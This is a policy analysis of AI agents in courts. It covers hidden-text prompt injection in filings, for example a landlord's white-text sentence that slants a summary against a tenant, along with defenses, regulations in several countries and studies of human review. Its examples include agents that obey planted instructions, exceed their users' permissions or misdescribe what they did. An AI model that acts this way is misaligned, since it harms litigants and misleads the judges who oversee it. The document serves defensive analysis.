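The design also works poorly for the questions that judges most want answered. Suppose the tenant argues that she withheld the third month's rent because the heating had failed. To assess this, a model has to read the lease, her letters and the landlord's reply together, so text from one side can again affect how it treats the other side's documents. The court could limit the model to the table, but the table might not contain the details needed to answer the question.

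What is missing is a guarantee that irrelevant text cannot change the model's conclusion, which Qu and colleagues write as a formula:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here, q is the judge's question, d is the case file, J is the model's conclusion, δ is the irrelevant text, and ⊕ means adding that text to the file. CaMeL protects the choice of tools and the movement of data, but neither it nor any of the other ten defenses that Qu and colleagues reviewed can guarantee that the conclusion stays the same when irrelevant text is added.

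In court, the parties may also disagree about what belongs in δ, the irrelevant text. The landlord might mention that the tenant also paid late two years ago and argue that this bears on her credibility, while she considers it a distraction. Software cannot remove the irrelevant text in advance, because deciding what is relevant is part of the judge's job.

### An agent that schedules hearings

Scheduling suits these designs better because the agent needs only a few facts from the filings. Suppose a clerk asks for a hearing date in May. The trusted model turns the request into a plan to collect each lawyer's available dates, compare them with the court's calendar, hold the first free slot and show it to the clerk. The plan includes no function for canceling a hearing or sending a notice.

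The quarantined model reads each lawyer's letter separately and returns only dates. Ordinary code rejects anything that is not a date in May. If the landlord's letter contains a hidden claim that the tenant has agreed to leave and the hearing should be canceled, the code rejects that claim because it is not a date.

Data-flow tracking would add a rule that a letter can be used to set only its sender's availability, so the landlord's lawyer could not mark the tenant's lawyer as busy. The sender label should come from the login used to file the letter, since anyone can type a false name in the letter itself.

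The restrictions also make the agent less helpful. A lawyer might write that she can attend on any Tuesday unless her client's surgery is moved. A field that accepts only dates cannot hold the condition, so the agent should pass the letter to the clerk. The design cannot detect whether a lawyer is lying about being busy.

The agent has the same problem as the summarizer once the clerk needs reasons as well as dates. Suppose the landlord asks to move the hearing forward and notes in his motion that the tenant objects. A hidden sentence in the motion could lead the quarantined model to describe it as routine and leave out the objection. The clerk, unaware that the tenant objects, then approves the new date. The tenant loses time to prepare, even though the agent followed its plan, used only permitted data and waited for approval.

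The court could add a field for the other side's consent and have the software accept "yes" only if that side has filed a document confirming it. That would protect the tenant in this case. The clerk would still need a fair description of the landlord's reasons to judge whether they are good enough. For a two-page motion, the clerk could read the original instead.

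## What do court authorities require?

Most rules on AI in courts require a person to check what the software produces, and few deal with software that acts by itself. The main exception is a set of guidelines published in Shenzhen in May 2026, which sets strict limits on court agents but carries no penalties. Brazil has the most detailed guidance on hidden text, also without penalties. The European Union has binding duties that will not apply to courts until December 2027.

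### Four risks and four prohibitions in Shenzhen

The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court wrote the guidelines with the Shenzhen Institute of Big Data (SRIBD), Tsinghua University's Institute for Internet Justice and the University of Hong Kong's law faculty. Because the court runs the system that the guidelines cover, the group had practical knowledge of the system but was not independent of it.

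Meng and Liu, who drafted the text, group the dangers of agents under four headings:

1. Judges may hand over their own work, for example by telling an agent to "generate the judgment" and skipping the steps of finding facts and applying the law.
2. Someone may corrupt the agent's instructions through a filing, an image, an audio file or a false statute. If the agent has long-term memory, the corruption can affect later cases.
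3. The agent may choose or build tools that break court procedure, even though the task appears complete.
4. The agent may misuse its access, reach data outside its limits or set off a chain of errors among other agents.

SRIBD's *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field*, an English summary on the institute's website, describes the second risk as an agent that may misinterpret instructions or execute them incorrectly. The Chinese text describes malicious rewriting and names litigants among the possible attackers. A foreign court that read only the summary could mistake a security rule for advice about accuracy.

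The guidelines set four prohibitions to address these risks. The first bars courts from delegating decisions. Judges must decide questions of evidence, fact, law and outcome themselves, and the software must intercept requests for a suggested ruling or a one-click conclusion. An agent that works through several steps must stop for human confirmation at every key decision. The guidelines do not define "key decision", which matters because clerical steps can have legal effects. In the earlier example of the misread deadline, a wrong date in one field led to a default.

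The second prohibition bars courts from training an agent on ungoverned data or putting such data in an agent's context. Ungoverned data is material that nobody has cleaned, masked and checked for security. Any law the agent relies on must come from a certified database, and the system must warn users about false legal information in filings.

The third prohibition covers uncertified skills, the add-ons that extend an agent. Users may not install their own, and the system must restrict agents from creating or fetching new ones. The court's technology managers and trial managers must jointly certify each skill and reassess it periodically. Joint review makes sense because a skill such as a deadline calculator can be free of malicious code and still apply the wrong procedural rule.

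The last prohibition is on bypassing safeguards such as network isolation, access limits, audit logs and circuit breakers. Under the same heading, an agent may see only data that its current task needs, that its user is allowed to see, and that software has already masked. Read literally, this conflicts with the guidelines' listing of bulk document service as a good use of agents, because serving a document requires a name and an address. A court could resolve this by having the agent prepare a masked notice and ordinary code add the recipient from the docket.

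The text often uses the word "prohibited", but it describes itself as a reference and guide. It sets no deadline, names no outside inspector and provides no penalty for a court that ignores it.

### The cost of keeping raw filings from an agent

The second prohibition contains the most demanding rule. In principle, a court may not give an agent original case documents before their contents have been extracted into structured data. This is meant to stop malicious instructions at the source.

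In the eviction case, a separate program would turn the landlord's petition into fields for the parties, the months of rent claimed, the amount and the order sought. The agent that updates the court's calendar would receive only those fields, not the PDF. If the fields accept only names, dates and amounts, they leave almost no room for the landlord's sentence in white text.

Something still has to read the petition. Ordinary code can extract data from a standard form, but a free-form petition usually requires a language model. The hidden sentence can still mislead that model, so the model should have no tools, like the quarantined models described earlier.

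Human checking would catch some extraction errors but would take a lot of staff time. Fulton County handles nearly 12,000 documents a month. Assuming it takes three minutes to compare each one with its extracted fields, checking them all would take about 600 hours a month, or about four full-time employees at 150 hours each. A long motion would take more than three minutes.

The rule's short fields also omit details such as the dates of the tenant's complaints about the heating. A free-text field would keep these details, but it would also let a party's sentences back into the agent's context.

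The rule therefore suits agents that schedule hearings or enter data much better than tools that compare evidence or draft reasons. Shenzhen's own system has to identify the disputed issues in a case, which is hard from short fields. The guidelines do not explain how the court structures such material, or who may approve the exceptions that the words "in principle" seem to allow. LexIA PJe, the Brazilian tool that automatically loads the whole case file, would need such an exception.

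A court that adopts the rule could base the exception on what the agent can do. An agent that can change the docket or send messages would receive only structured fields. A drafting assistant that can do neither could read the cleaned text of the filings, and the judge would accept the risk that a party might still slant the draft.

### China's national rules

China's Supreme People's Court published its general policy, *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, on December 8, 2022, eight days after the release of ChatGPT. The policy bars AI from making a judge's decision, however far the technology advances. AI output is only a reference, and users may refuse AI assistance or stop using it at any time. Courts must also classify their data by sensitivity and use ethics reviews, compliance reviews and security assessments to reduce risk.

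The opinions encourage uses that an attacker might want to manipulate, including automatic recommendations of addresses for service and help finding and seizing property, but they contain nothing about agents or hidden text. The University of Oxford describes them as guidance and notes that China has no dedicated law on AI in criminal proceedings.

In November 2026, the Supreme People's Court reported two meetings on a draft opinion about AI-assisted adjudication, which would replace or supplement its existing rules. Some intermediate and local courts are testing the software. Officials and experts at the meetings proposed ethics tests before a system starts, monitoring while it runs and an assessment afterward. One proposal would put the red lines and prohibitions in their own chapter, bringing the national text closer to Shenzhen's. The court did not say in its announcement whether agents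 will get separate rules.

One participant argued that running the software inside the courts' own network effectively prevents information contamination. A closed network keeps out poisoned websites, but it doesn't keep out hostile filings, because the court itself brings those into the network.

The Cyberspace Administration, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry, none of them court authorities, issued China's national policy on AI agents on May 8, 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The policy identifies 19 areas of use, including judicial services.

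The Chinese policy translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* divides decisions into those only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorization, and those an agent may make alone. Users must keep the final say, and agents must not exceed the authority users give them. The policy calls for clear boundaries between these groups but does not define them for courts. A judge's ruling clearly belongs in the first group, but a change to a hearing date could arguably belong in any of the three.

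The national policy encourages agents that assist courts throughout a case, including by reviewing evidence and generating legal documents. Shenzhen's guidelines list handing evidence review entirely to an agent as a danger. A court can follow both if the agent organizes the evidence and the judge assesses it, but the national policy puts more weight on expanding use.

Under the policy, regulators will also tighten control of "sensitive sectors", where they will decide which uses to permit and may require registration, testing and recalls. The policy does not list these sectors. Geopolitechs expects judicial assistants to face the stricter rules, which seems likely. The policy also supports mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare and public security, but courts are not among them. It sets no fines or start date.

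Binding duties come from China's general cybersecurity law, which the legislature amended effective January 2026. In *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*, law professor Zhao (2026) argues that existing duties may not cover every risk from agents, because harm can start with a developer, an operator, a user who grants too much access or a stranger who plants text. Zhao would extend duties to developers, operators and users according to how much control each actually has. If a court's agent leaked a sealed file, applying this approach would mean asking who could have prevented it: the supplier that built the tool, the court that set its permissions or the clerk who approved the request.

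### Brazil's inventory and maturity levels

Brazil has a binding rule on court AI, Resolution 615, which the Conselho Nacional de Justiça (CNJ) adopted in March 2025. It governs how courts develop and monitor AI and classifies systems by risk, but leaves the details of security to a national committee on judicial AI. The committee's work led to a nonbinding technical note on security, dated June 9, 2026, which contains the advice on separating hidden text described earlier.

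The council unanimously approved the note less than a month after the fines in Parauapebas. In the ruling that records the vote, CNJ's *Nota Técnica* (2026), the rapporteur cites that case and the hidden commands that the Superior Court of Justice had already found. He argues that a weakness in one court's tool can spread when several courts share a national platform.

The note proposes measures to the courts as an initial technical reference, and binding rules are left for later. It does not cover the Supreme Federal Court, which the council does not supervise, although hidden commands have appeared there too.

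Among the proposals, a national inventory would reveal the most about Brazil's exposure. Courts already register AI systems on a platform called Sinapses. The council wants to add at least 15 fields, including ones that record whether a system reads outside documents, handles sealed data, connects to the case-management system, separates suspicious text and has undergone adversarial testing. The council could use this information to find the tools that read hostile filings and also hold sealed data, and audit them first.

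The fields would reveal less about agents. "Connects to the case-management system" covers both a tool that reads a docket and one that can close a case. The note is mainly about software that summarizes, classifies, searches and drafts, and it sets no rule on whose login an agent should use. Two more fields, listing the actions a system can take and the account it uses to take them, would provide much of the missing information.

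The council asks courts to phase in the safeguards because doing everything at once could cause technical and budget problems. It also fears that courts would respond with empty paperwork. The note sorts the measures into three levels of maturity:

- Initial measures include human supervision, logs, basic checks on output, a policy for sealed data and a declaration that the system reads outside documents.
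- Recommended measures include safe text extraction, separation of suspicious content, structured answers and links to evidence.
- Advanced measures include attacks by a test team, checks on the document stores used for retrieval and regular security audits.

This order is affordable, but it leaves the main defense against white text until the second level. A court could complete every initial measure and still send the landlord's hidden sentence to its model. It would not have tested for this weakness either, because adversarial tests come last. The council partly corrects for this by giving priority to generative systems that read outside documents. It would be safer to require courts to separate out hidden text before any such system handles live cases, and to let low-risk tools follow the slower path.

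The council also allows extra time for existing contracts, which it wants suppliers to adapt gradually so that essential services do not stop. More complex work may go through a cybersecurity program that the council runs with the United Nations Development Programme, which gives the plan some technical and financial support.

### The European Union's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act treats some judicial AI as high-risk. The duties for those systems, such as risk management and human oversight, now start on December 2, 2027, as Chen and Xu (2026) note in *人工智能司法应用须守住人本底线*, a commentary on judicial AI.

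The Act covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Its recitals exclude purely administrative work that does not affect justice in individual cases, such as removing names from judgments. Coverage therefore depends more on whether a system assists with judging than on how much security risk it poses. A research assistant that cannot change anything is covered, while an agent that sends notices for a clerk's office may not be, depending on whether a regulator thinks its work affects individual cases.

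The Act's cybersecurity article is broad enough to cover white text in petitions, though it does not mention it. High-risk systems must withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their output and, where appropriate, include measures against inputs designed to make a model err, such as the landlord's sentence. The Act also requires automatic logs, which the organization using the system must generally keep for at least six months. Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities.

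The EU AI Act has no specific rule that an agent's access must match its user's. A regulator could treat a service account with too much access as a failure of risk management or cybersecurity, but the Act does not state this. Each member state also decides to what extent public authorities can be fined, so a court could be fined for a breach in one country but not for the same breach in another.

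### American and English guidance

The US federal courts adopted interim guidance on AI in July 2025. Robert Conrad, the director of their administrative office, described it to the Senate that October. The guidance allows judges and staff to use AI, warns against delegating core judicial functions and tells users to verify the results independently. It also encourages each court to write its own policy. These principles address careless users and unreliable models but offer little help against a filing written to mislead the software.

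California's Rule 10.430 is binding, which matters for the pilots in Los Angeles and Riverside. It requires any state court that permits generative AI to adopt a policy on it. The policy must keep confidential information out of public AI systems and require users to take reasonable steps to check accuracy. The rule does not cover hidden text, an agent's login or logs of the agent's actions. Connecticut's rule on verifying AI output had a similar gap, as the Elliott case showed.

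The October 2025 edition of the guidance for judges in England and Wales warns of hidden "white text" that a computer can read and a person cannot. It came out months before the first publicized fine in Brazil. The guidance says judges remain personally responsible for whatever they issue in their names, but it gives no method for finding hidden text.

The English guidance also tells judges to treat anything they enter into a public chatbot as published to the world, and to report accidental disclosures to a senior judge and the Judicial Office. This advice is sensible for a person using a chatbot, but it cannot determine which records a court-wide agent may open, because individual judges do not set the permissions of the agent's service account.

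### How the rules compare

| Rules | Legal force | Scope | Permissions | Untrusted documents | Logging | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen guidelines | Guidance | Agents in judicial work | Tied to the user, case and job | No raw filings, in principle | Every operation | Alerts to staff, no outside report |
| Supreme People's Court opinions | National judicial policy | AI in Chinese courts | Data classified by sensitivity | None | General duty of traceability | Emergency response, no reporting procedure |
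| China's agent policy | Government policy without fines | Agents in all sectors | Within the user's authorization | Names data poisoning as a risk | Encourages traceable records for key uses | General risk warnings |
| Brazil's technical note | Guidance under a binding resolution | AI in courts the CNJ supervises | General access controls, none specific to agents | Separate hidden text and treat all filings as untrusted | Inputs, outputs, versions and users | Existing court cybersecurity procedures |
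| EU AI Act | Binding for courts from December 2027 | AI that helps judges with facts and law | No specific rule | Resistance to manipulated inputs | Automatic logs | Providers report serious incidents |
| California Rule 10.430 | Binding | Generative AI in state courts | No confidential data in public systems | None | None | None |
| English and Welsh guidance | Guidance | Judges and their staff | No private data in public chatbots | Warns of white text | None | Report accidental disclosures |

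The strictest rules on permissions and raw filings are in a text that no court has to follow, while the binding rules are broader and leave more to interpretation. A court could copy Shenzhen's access limits and Brazil's treatment of hidden text into its supplier contracts, which would turn guidance into an obligation the court could enforce, at least against the supplier.

### Where a person is the only safeguard

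The American federal principles, California's rule, the English guidance and the Chinese opinions of 2022 all rely on a person to notice a bad result in an individual case. The Chinese opinions also call for security assessments of the system. Human review works reasonably well for an invented citation, which a judge can look up, but badly for omissions like the one in the eviction summary.

In its ruling, Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) treats a declaration that the decision remains human as insufficient. Judges also need to see the sources, the logs and any text the system has set aside. Chen and Xu similarly argue that human control in China must mean that a judge can check the basis of an answer and reject the answer, not just formally sign a machine's conclusion.

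Training is also uneven. According to the University of Oxford, training on AI in Chinese criminal justice is neither mandatory nor systematic. Brazil's note recommends, but does not require, continuing training for judges, staff and technical teams, in proportion to their duties and the importance of the system. Even trained judges need software to reveal white text hidden in a PDF.

### Missing evidence of compliance

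No public audit compares Shenzhen's system with the four prohibitions. SRIBD says the system improves quality and efficiency, but gives no results from security tests. It also does not report how often raw filings reach an agent, or whether anyone has tried to make the system exceed a user's permissions.

Brazil's Superior Court of Justice looks for hidden commands, but there are no public figures on how many of the country's systems separate hidden text or have passed adversarial tests. The expanded inventory could provide those figures, but courts that fill in their own entries may describe safeguards they have installed and never tested. The council wants the inventory to measure real exposure, and to do that it would need to test a sample of systems itself.

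The EU's duties for judicial systems do not apply yet, so compliance with them cannot be measured. In California, a court's published policy is not proof that its supplier's software follows the court's rules.

Courts have a good reason to keep some test results private, since a list of successful attacks would help future attackers. They could still publish how many systems they tested, how many altered petitions changed a system's answer and how many requests for sealed records the software wrongly allowed. These totals would do little to help a litigant who wants to hide white text in a petition, and they would let outsiders compare courts that follow the same guidance.

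## Can judges and staff catch, stop and undo an agent's mistakes?

Judges and staff catch some of an agent's mistakes. But in experiments, people often missed errors in work that looked complete, and they approved actions they should have refused. They did better when the software showed them the evidence and the effect of an action. A court can usually correct a wrong docket entry, but a ruling made after the judge read a slanted summary is much harder to correct, because nobody can easily tell how the summary affected the judge.

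### Why courts rely on people

Courts need a person who is legally responsible for each decision. Brazil's Resolution 615 makes judges who use AI fully responsible for their decisions and requires them to review the output critically. Meng and Liu also insist in the Shenzhen guidelines that an identifiable person be responsible. Legal responsibility gives judges a reason to check the output and the parties someone to hold to account, but it does not ensure that judges have the time or information to check well.

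People can also apply limits that a request leaves out. Wang and colleagues argue that users rarely state every limit, so a second model checking the agent cannot reliably tell from the request whether an action is acceptable. An attacker may also be able to fool the second model with the same text that fooled the agent. None of the 21 agent products they examined relies on a model alone to decide whether an action is safe, and 15 ask the user to approve actions during the task.

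People have also noticed hidden text. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* stresses that the judge in the Connecticut case found it without a detection tool. But nobody knows how many other attempts people have missed.

Litigants can also catch mistakes. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey each withdrew a ruling after litigants pointed out nonexistent allegations, misstated case outcomes and made-up quotes, according to R Street Institute's *Due Processing*, which attributes the errors to excessive trust in automated systems. The judges' chambers had missed these errors. Former judge Shira Scheindlin said in ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame* that in her chambers the judge reviewed each draft very carefully. Litigants can look up a quote in a published ruling, but they normally don't see the summary a judge read before writing the ruling.

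### Review at four minutes a case

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant court evidence in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. They audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles Superior Court had granted default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed too late. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment.

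These errors occurred under ordinary human review. The court's research attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements, in files that averaged about 55 pages. The law students who did the audit took 14.1 minutes per case. With up to 30,000 requests a year, review at the students' pace would take about 7,000 hours instead of 2,000.

Worledge and colleagues then had 66 law students review cases, some of them with an AI assistant that made a recommendation on each requirement and linked it to quotes from the file. With the assistant, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and the time per requirement fell by 25.9%. Students with the assistant rejected 94% of requests that did not match the original complaint, while students without it rejected 61%, but there were only 18 such requests.

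Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students would have avoided. The results support using a well-sourced assistant for this kind of checklist. They are weaker evidence about attacks, because the assistant's mistakes were accidental and the students had up to ten minutes per case.

Supporters of court AI say it can ease backlogs caused by a shortage of judges and support staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*. The same shortage leaves judges and staff less time to check what the AI produces.

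### Mistakes that look like finished work

An agent's mistakes are harder to catch when its work looks correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty code that still passed the visible checks. Participants failed to fix the fault in 43 of 71 tasks. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

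In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one check beyond the required one, but many checks could not have revealed the fault. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

A judge could make the same kind of mistake with the eviction summary that leaves out the tenant's payments. Every amount in the summary may match the ledger, so the judge has to check the ledger for payments missing from the summary.

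Vigilance also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent fault. The second group had only six people, so this result is tentative. If it holds for courts, an alert about one petition may do little to help judges and staff catch errors in the next day's files.

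Few people notice when an agent is deceiving them. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed attacks by a compromised agent. In some scenarios, experts in the field were more susceptible than other participants.

Judges have legal training that these participants lacked, but training does not remove ordinary biases. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research that found confirmation bias and anchoring among jurors and professional judges. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or idea one meets. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* cites a study of 167 federal magistrate judges that also found anchoring. A judge who reads a slanted summary before the file could anchor on it.

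The CONPEDI paper argues that when a hidden command succeeds undetected, human supervision has failed. This is a persuasive criticism of the court as an institution, but it is too harsh on the individual judge. A judge may check every cited page and still miss an omission because the court supplied a tool that neither separates hidden text nor shows what it left out.

CNJ puts more of the responsibility for effective review on the system. It warns that review can become a formality, especially in courts with many cases, unless reviewers have logs, sources, flagged passages and marked uncertainties.

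### Approving an agent's actions

When an agent can take actions, reviewers also have to decide whether to allow them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance.

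People who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of the overreaching ones. Some of these were arguably helpful. For example, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, they still approved 32%. A court clerk should be stricter, because even a helpful action may need a judge's authorization.

Another group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They did worse, and about 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Participants in every group reported a high sense of control.

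Frequent approval requests can lead people to approve automatically. Wang and colleagues note that one programming task can produce dozens of requests, and compare these to browser security warnings, which users click through without reading more than 90% of the time. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 52.3% of surveyed software practitioners said they check the result once the agent has finished, rather than supervising each step. Checking afterwards can work for a draft, but it is too late if the agent has already served a notice.

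A better approval screen can help reviewers catch an agent's mistakes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so the reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the request with earlier steps.

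They had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions using one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

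Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect reduced unsafe approvals further, but this may be due to chance, since the adjusted estimate ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

An ordinary prompt might ask a court clerk to approve sending "notice.pdf" to a landlord. A better screen would show, word for word, the clerk's instruction to keep the tenant's new address private, along with the warning "This notice contains an address from a sealed form. Sending it will give the landlord that address." The clerk could open both the form and the notice from the same screen.

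A statement of the agent's actions should come from software that records them, because a manipulated agent might describe them falsely. Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a reviewer would sometimes get no warning. When the software blocked suspicious actions automatically, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. A court should therefore let software block clear violations and reserve human approval for actions that require judgment.

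### Sources, flags and training

A source link is useful only if the source contains the quote. In Worledge and colleagues' assistant, the model first picks out quotes, and ordinary code then looks for each one in the case file. The model writes its recommendation using only the quotes the code finds. This prevents invented quotes but not omissions, so a court could also show the judge which pages the summary doesn't cite. In the eviction case, the judge could first check any uncited ledger page.

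Judges need to see a flag when a document contains hidden text. Thomson Reuters writes that its CoCounsel product reads documents as images, so it never receives text that a person cannot see. That should keep hidden text from altering CoCounsel's summary, but the judge will learn that someone tried to alter it only if a separate check compares the page image with the stored text.

Training can change how judges use AI. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,559 judges in Pakistan. One group received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training on how to use it, a second received JudgeGPT and only general training on technology and law, and a third received only the general training. The targeted training increased use about fourfold compared with the general training. It also moved judges toward improving and summarizing text and away from open-ended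 legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify.

Districts with more of the specially trained judges resolved more cases, and appeals fell slightly. These results are encouraging, but appeals are a poor measure of manipulation because a party who never learns that a summary was slanted cannot appeal on that ground. Summarizing is also the task where a hidden instruction can most easily cause an omission that no one notices.

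Training should include practice at finding planted errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 28% of silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. They aimed their checks better rather than checking more often. Part of the gain may have come from practice with the tasks. A court could plant omissions in summaries of closed cases, measure how many its staff find, and show them what they missed.

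### What the audit log must hold

An investigator needs enough information to reconstruct what the agent did. CNJ recommends preserving:

- the source document and a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the relevant passages
- the versions of the model and the court's standing instructions, with the settings used
- the input, the output, the user and the context of the request
- the filters that ran, the alerts they raised and the steps staff took to contain the problem

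An agent that can change records needs a fuller log than one that can only read them. The log should include every tool call, the old and new values of each field, who approved the change and what the approval screen showed. Staff may need the old values to restore a record, and they need to know what the screen showed to tell whether a clerk ignored a warning or never received one.

The agent must not be able to edit its own log. Staff should also keep a separate, restricted copy of suspicious files as evidence.

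### Stopping an agent and those connected to it

Meng and Liu say a circuit breaker should trip when, for example, an agent's output is in the wrong format, its confidence score is below a set threshold, or it takes too long to respond. The system should then pause the agent and every later step that depends on it, isolate the faulty part and notify staff. If an add-on doesn't behave as expected, the system should also return the task to a safe state.

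These triggers would miss many legal errors. In the earlier debt example, an agent misread a deadline of March 31 as March 3, and other agents entered a default on March 4. The wrong date was correctly formatted, and the agent might have produced it quickly and with high confidence. A court should add triggers based on legal consequences, such as an unusual number of defaults in one day, a notice to an address not on the docket, or a deadline that does not match the order that set it.

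Pausing only the later steps may also leave the agent that made the error running. If the alarm sounds when the third agent enters the default, it was an earlier agent that misread the date. Staff should use the log to trace the date back to that agent, pause it too, and check the other deadlines it has entered.

The case-management system should enforce the stop by canceling the agents' credentials and holding their unsent notices. Clerks then take over urgent work, so the court needs a list of unfinished tasks and their deadlines.

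### Restoring the record

Restoring the whole database from the previous night's backup would remove the false default, but it would also remove every genuine filing made since then. Reversing only the affected entries is safer.

In the debt case, a clerk would change the deadline back to March 31 and the court would cancel the default, each by adding a new dated entry. The old entries should remain visible with a note that they were wrong, because someone may already have relied on them. Staff would then search for anything that followed from the default, such as a request to take money from the defendant's wages.

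Software cannot recall a notice that the defendant has already read. The court would have to send a correction and might need to extend the deadline, since the defendant may have stopped preparing an answer. If the creditor has already collected money, the court may have to order its return.

### One incident, from alert to re-run

Suppose the judge in the eviction case has read an AI summary that leaves out the tenant's payments. Two days later, before the judge rules, new software finds the white sentence in the landlord's petition. The court could respond in six steps:

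1. **Contain the problem.** The system stops its AI tools from using the petition, pauses any agent working on the case and warns the judge not to rely on the summary.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** Staff save the original PDF, its hash, the hidden sentence and its position, the summary and the relevant logs. They also ask the supplier to keep the same model version available.
3. **Find what else is affected.** Staff search for other summaries, notes and drafts based on the petition, and for the same sentence in other filings.
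4. **Tell the parties.** A clerk records the discovery in the case file, as CNJ recommends. The entry identifies the document, the kind of hidden text, what the AI did with it, the time of detection and the software versions.
5. **Run the task again.** Staff use the same model and settings on the original petition and on a copy without the hidden sentence.
6. **Return to the documents.** The judge reads the petition and the ledger directly, and both sides can comment on what the staff found.

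The re-run needs several attempts because a model can give different answers to the same request. If the summary leaves out the payments in 9 of 10 runs with the hidden sentence and in 1 of 10 without it, the sentence very probably caused the omission. If the payments are missing in half of the runs either way, the model may be bad at reading ledgers, which would be a wider problem for the court.

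The CNJ says the clerk's entry should record only what the system detected and leave any penalty to the judge. This protects a lawyer who may not have written the text. For serious incidents, the CNJ refers courts to Brazil's existing procedures for judicial cybersecurity teams.

According to the CONPEDI paper, Brazil has no national procedure for revealing hidden text, preserving software versions, running a controlled test or letting the parties challenge the technical evidence. CNJ's nonbinding note covers some of this, but leaves open who should run the test when the court may have been at fault. An outside expert would be more credible than the staff who chose the tool.

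### What happens to the ruling?

Suppose the judge had already ruled for the landlord. No court is known to have had to decide what to do with a ruling shaped by a manipulated summary, because nobody has yet shown that hidden text changed a ruling. Existing law offers only partial guidance.

The strongest case is for disclosing hidden text to the other side. If such text is like an ex parte communication, as the Connecticut judge reasoned, the other side has a right to answer it. The CONPEDI paper adds that the other side may not know the court uses AI. A court that worries disclosure would invite weak appeals or help attackers can report what it found without explaining how its detector works.

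A court's disclosure should include whether the judge saw the agent's output. According to ABA Journal, one of the two federal judges who withdrew rulings would attribute the mistakes only to "clerical errors". If a court explains so little, the tenant cannot tell whether she has grounds to challenge the ruling. R Street Institute notes that judges face few formal consequences for mistakes like those in the withdrawn rulings.

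Reopening a final judgment is harder, because people need to be able to rely on it. Rule 60 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge set aside a judgment for an opponent's fraud or misconduct if the losing side asks within a year. It also preserves the power to set aside a judgment for fraud on the court, which the one-year deadline doesn't limit. Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure allows a separate action to overturn a final judgment won by deceit, usually within two years. A hidden instruction from the winning side could fit these rules, but the losing side may still have to show that it affected the case.

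The most drastic option is nullity, or treating the ruling as invalid. Supporters could argue that the tenant never had a fair hearing and cannot prove what influenced the judge, since the court controls the logs. But automatic nullity would also void a ruling by a judge who had read the whole file and ignored the summary. It could also give a new hearing to an attacker who hid text and then lost the case. Under Brazilian law, courts generally do not annul a procedural act if the defect harmed nobody.

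*State v. Loomis*, an American case about a different kind of software, gives limited support to the narrower approach. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a sentencing judge to use a risk score from a program whose workings neither the defense nor the judges could inspect, which suggests that opaque software does not automatically invalidate a decision. The case is weak authority on hidden instructions because, as the CONPEDI paper points out, one of the parties has used them to contaminate the result.

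A fair compromise would shift the burden of proof to the winner. If the winner's hidden text reached the court's AI and the judge opened its summary, the court should presume harm and review the original documents again. The winner could rebut this by showing that the text had no effect, for example with a re-run without the text that gives the same summary and a ruling that addresses the omitted payments. A different judge should do the review where possible, because the first may still be influenced by the slanted account. The court should also suspend the eviction during the review, since a later ruling in the tenant's favor may not get her home back.
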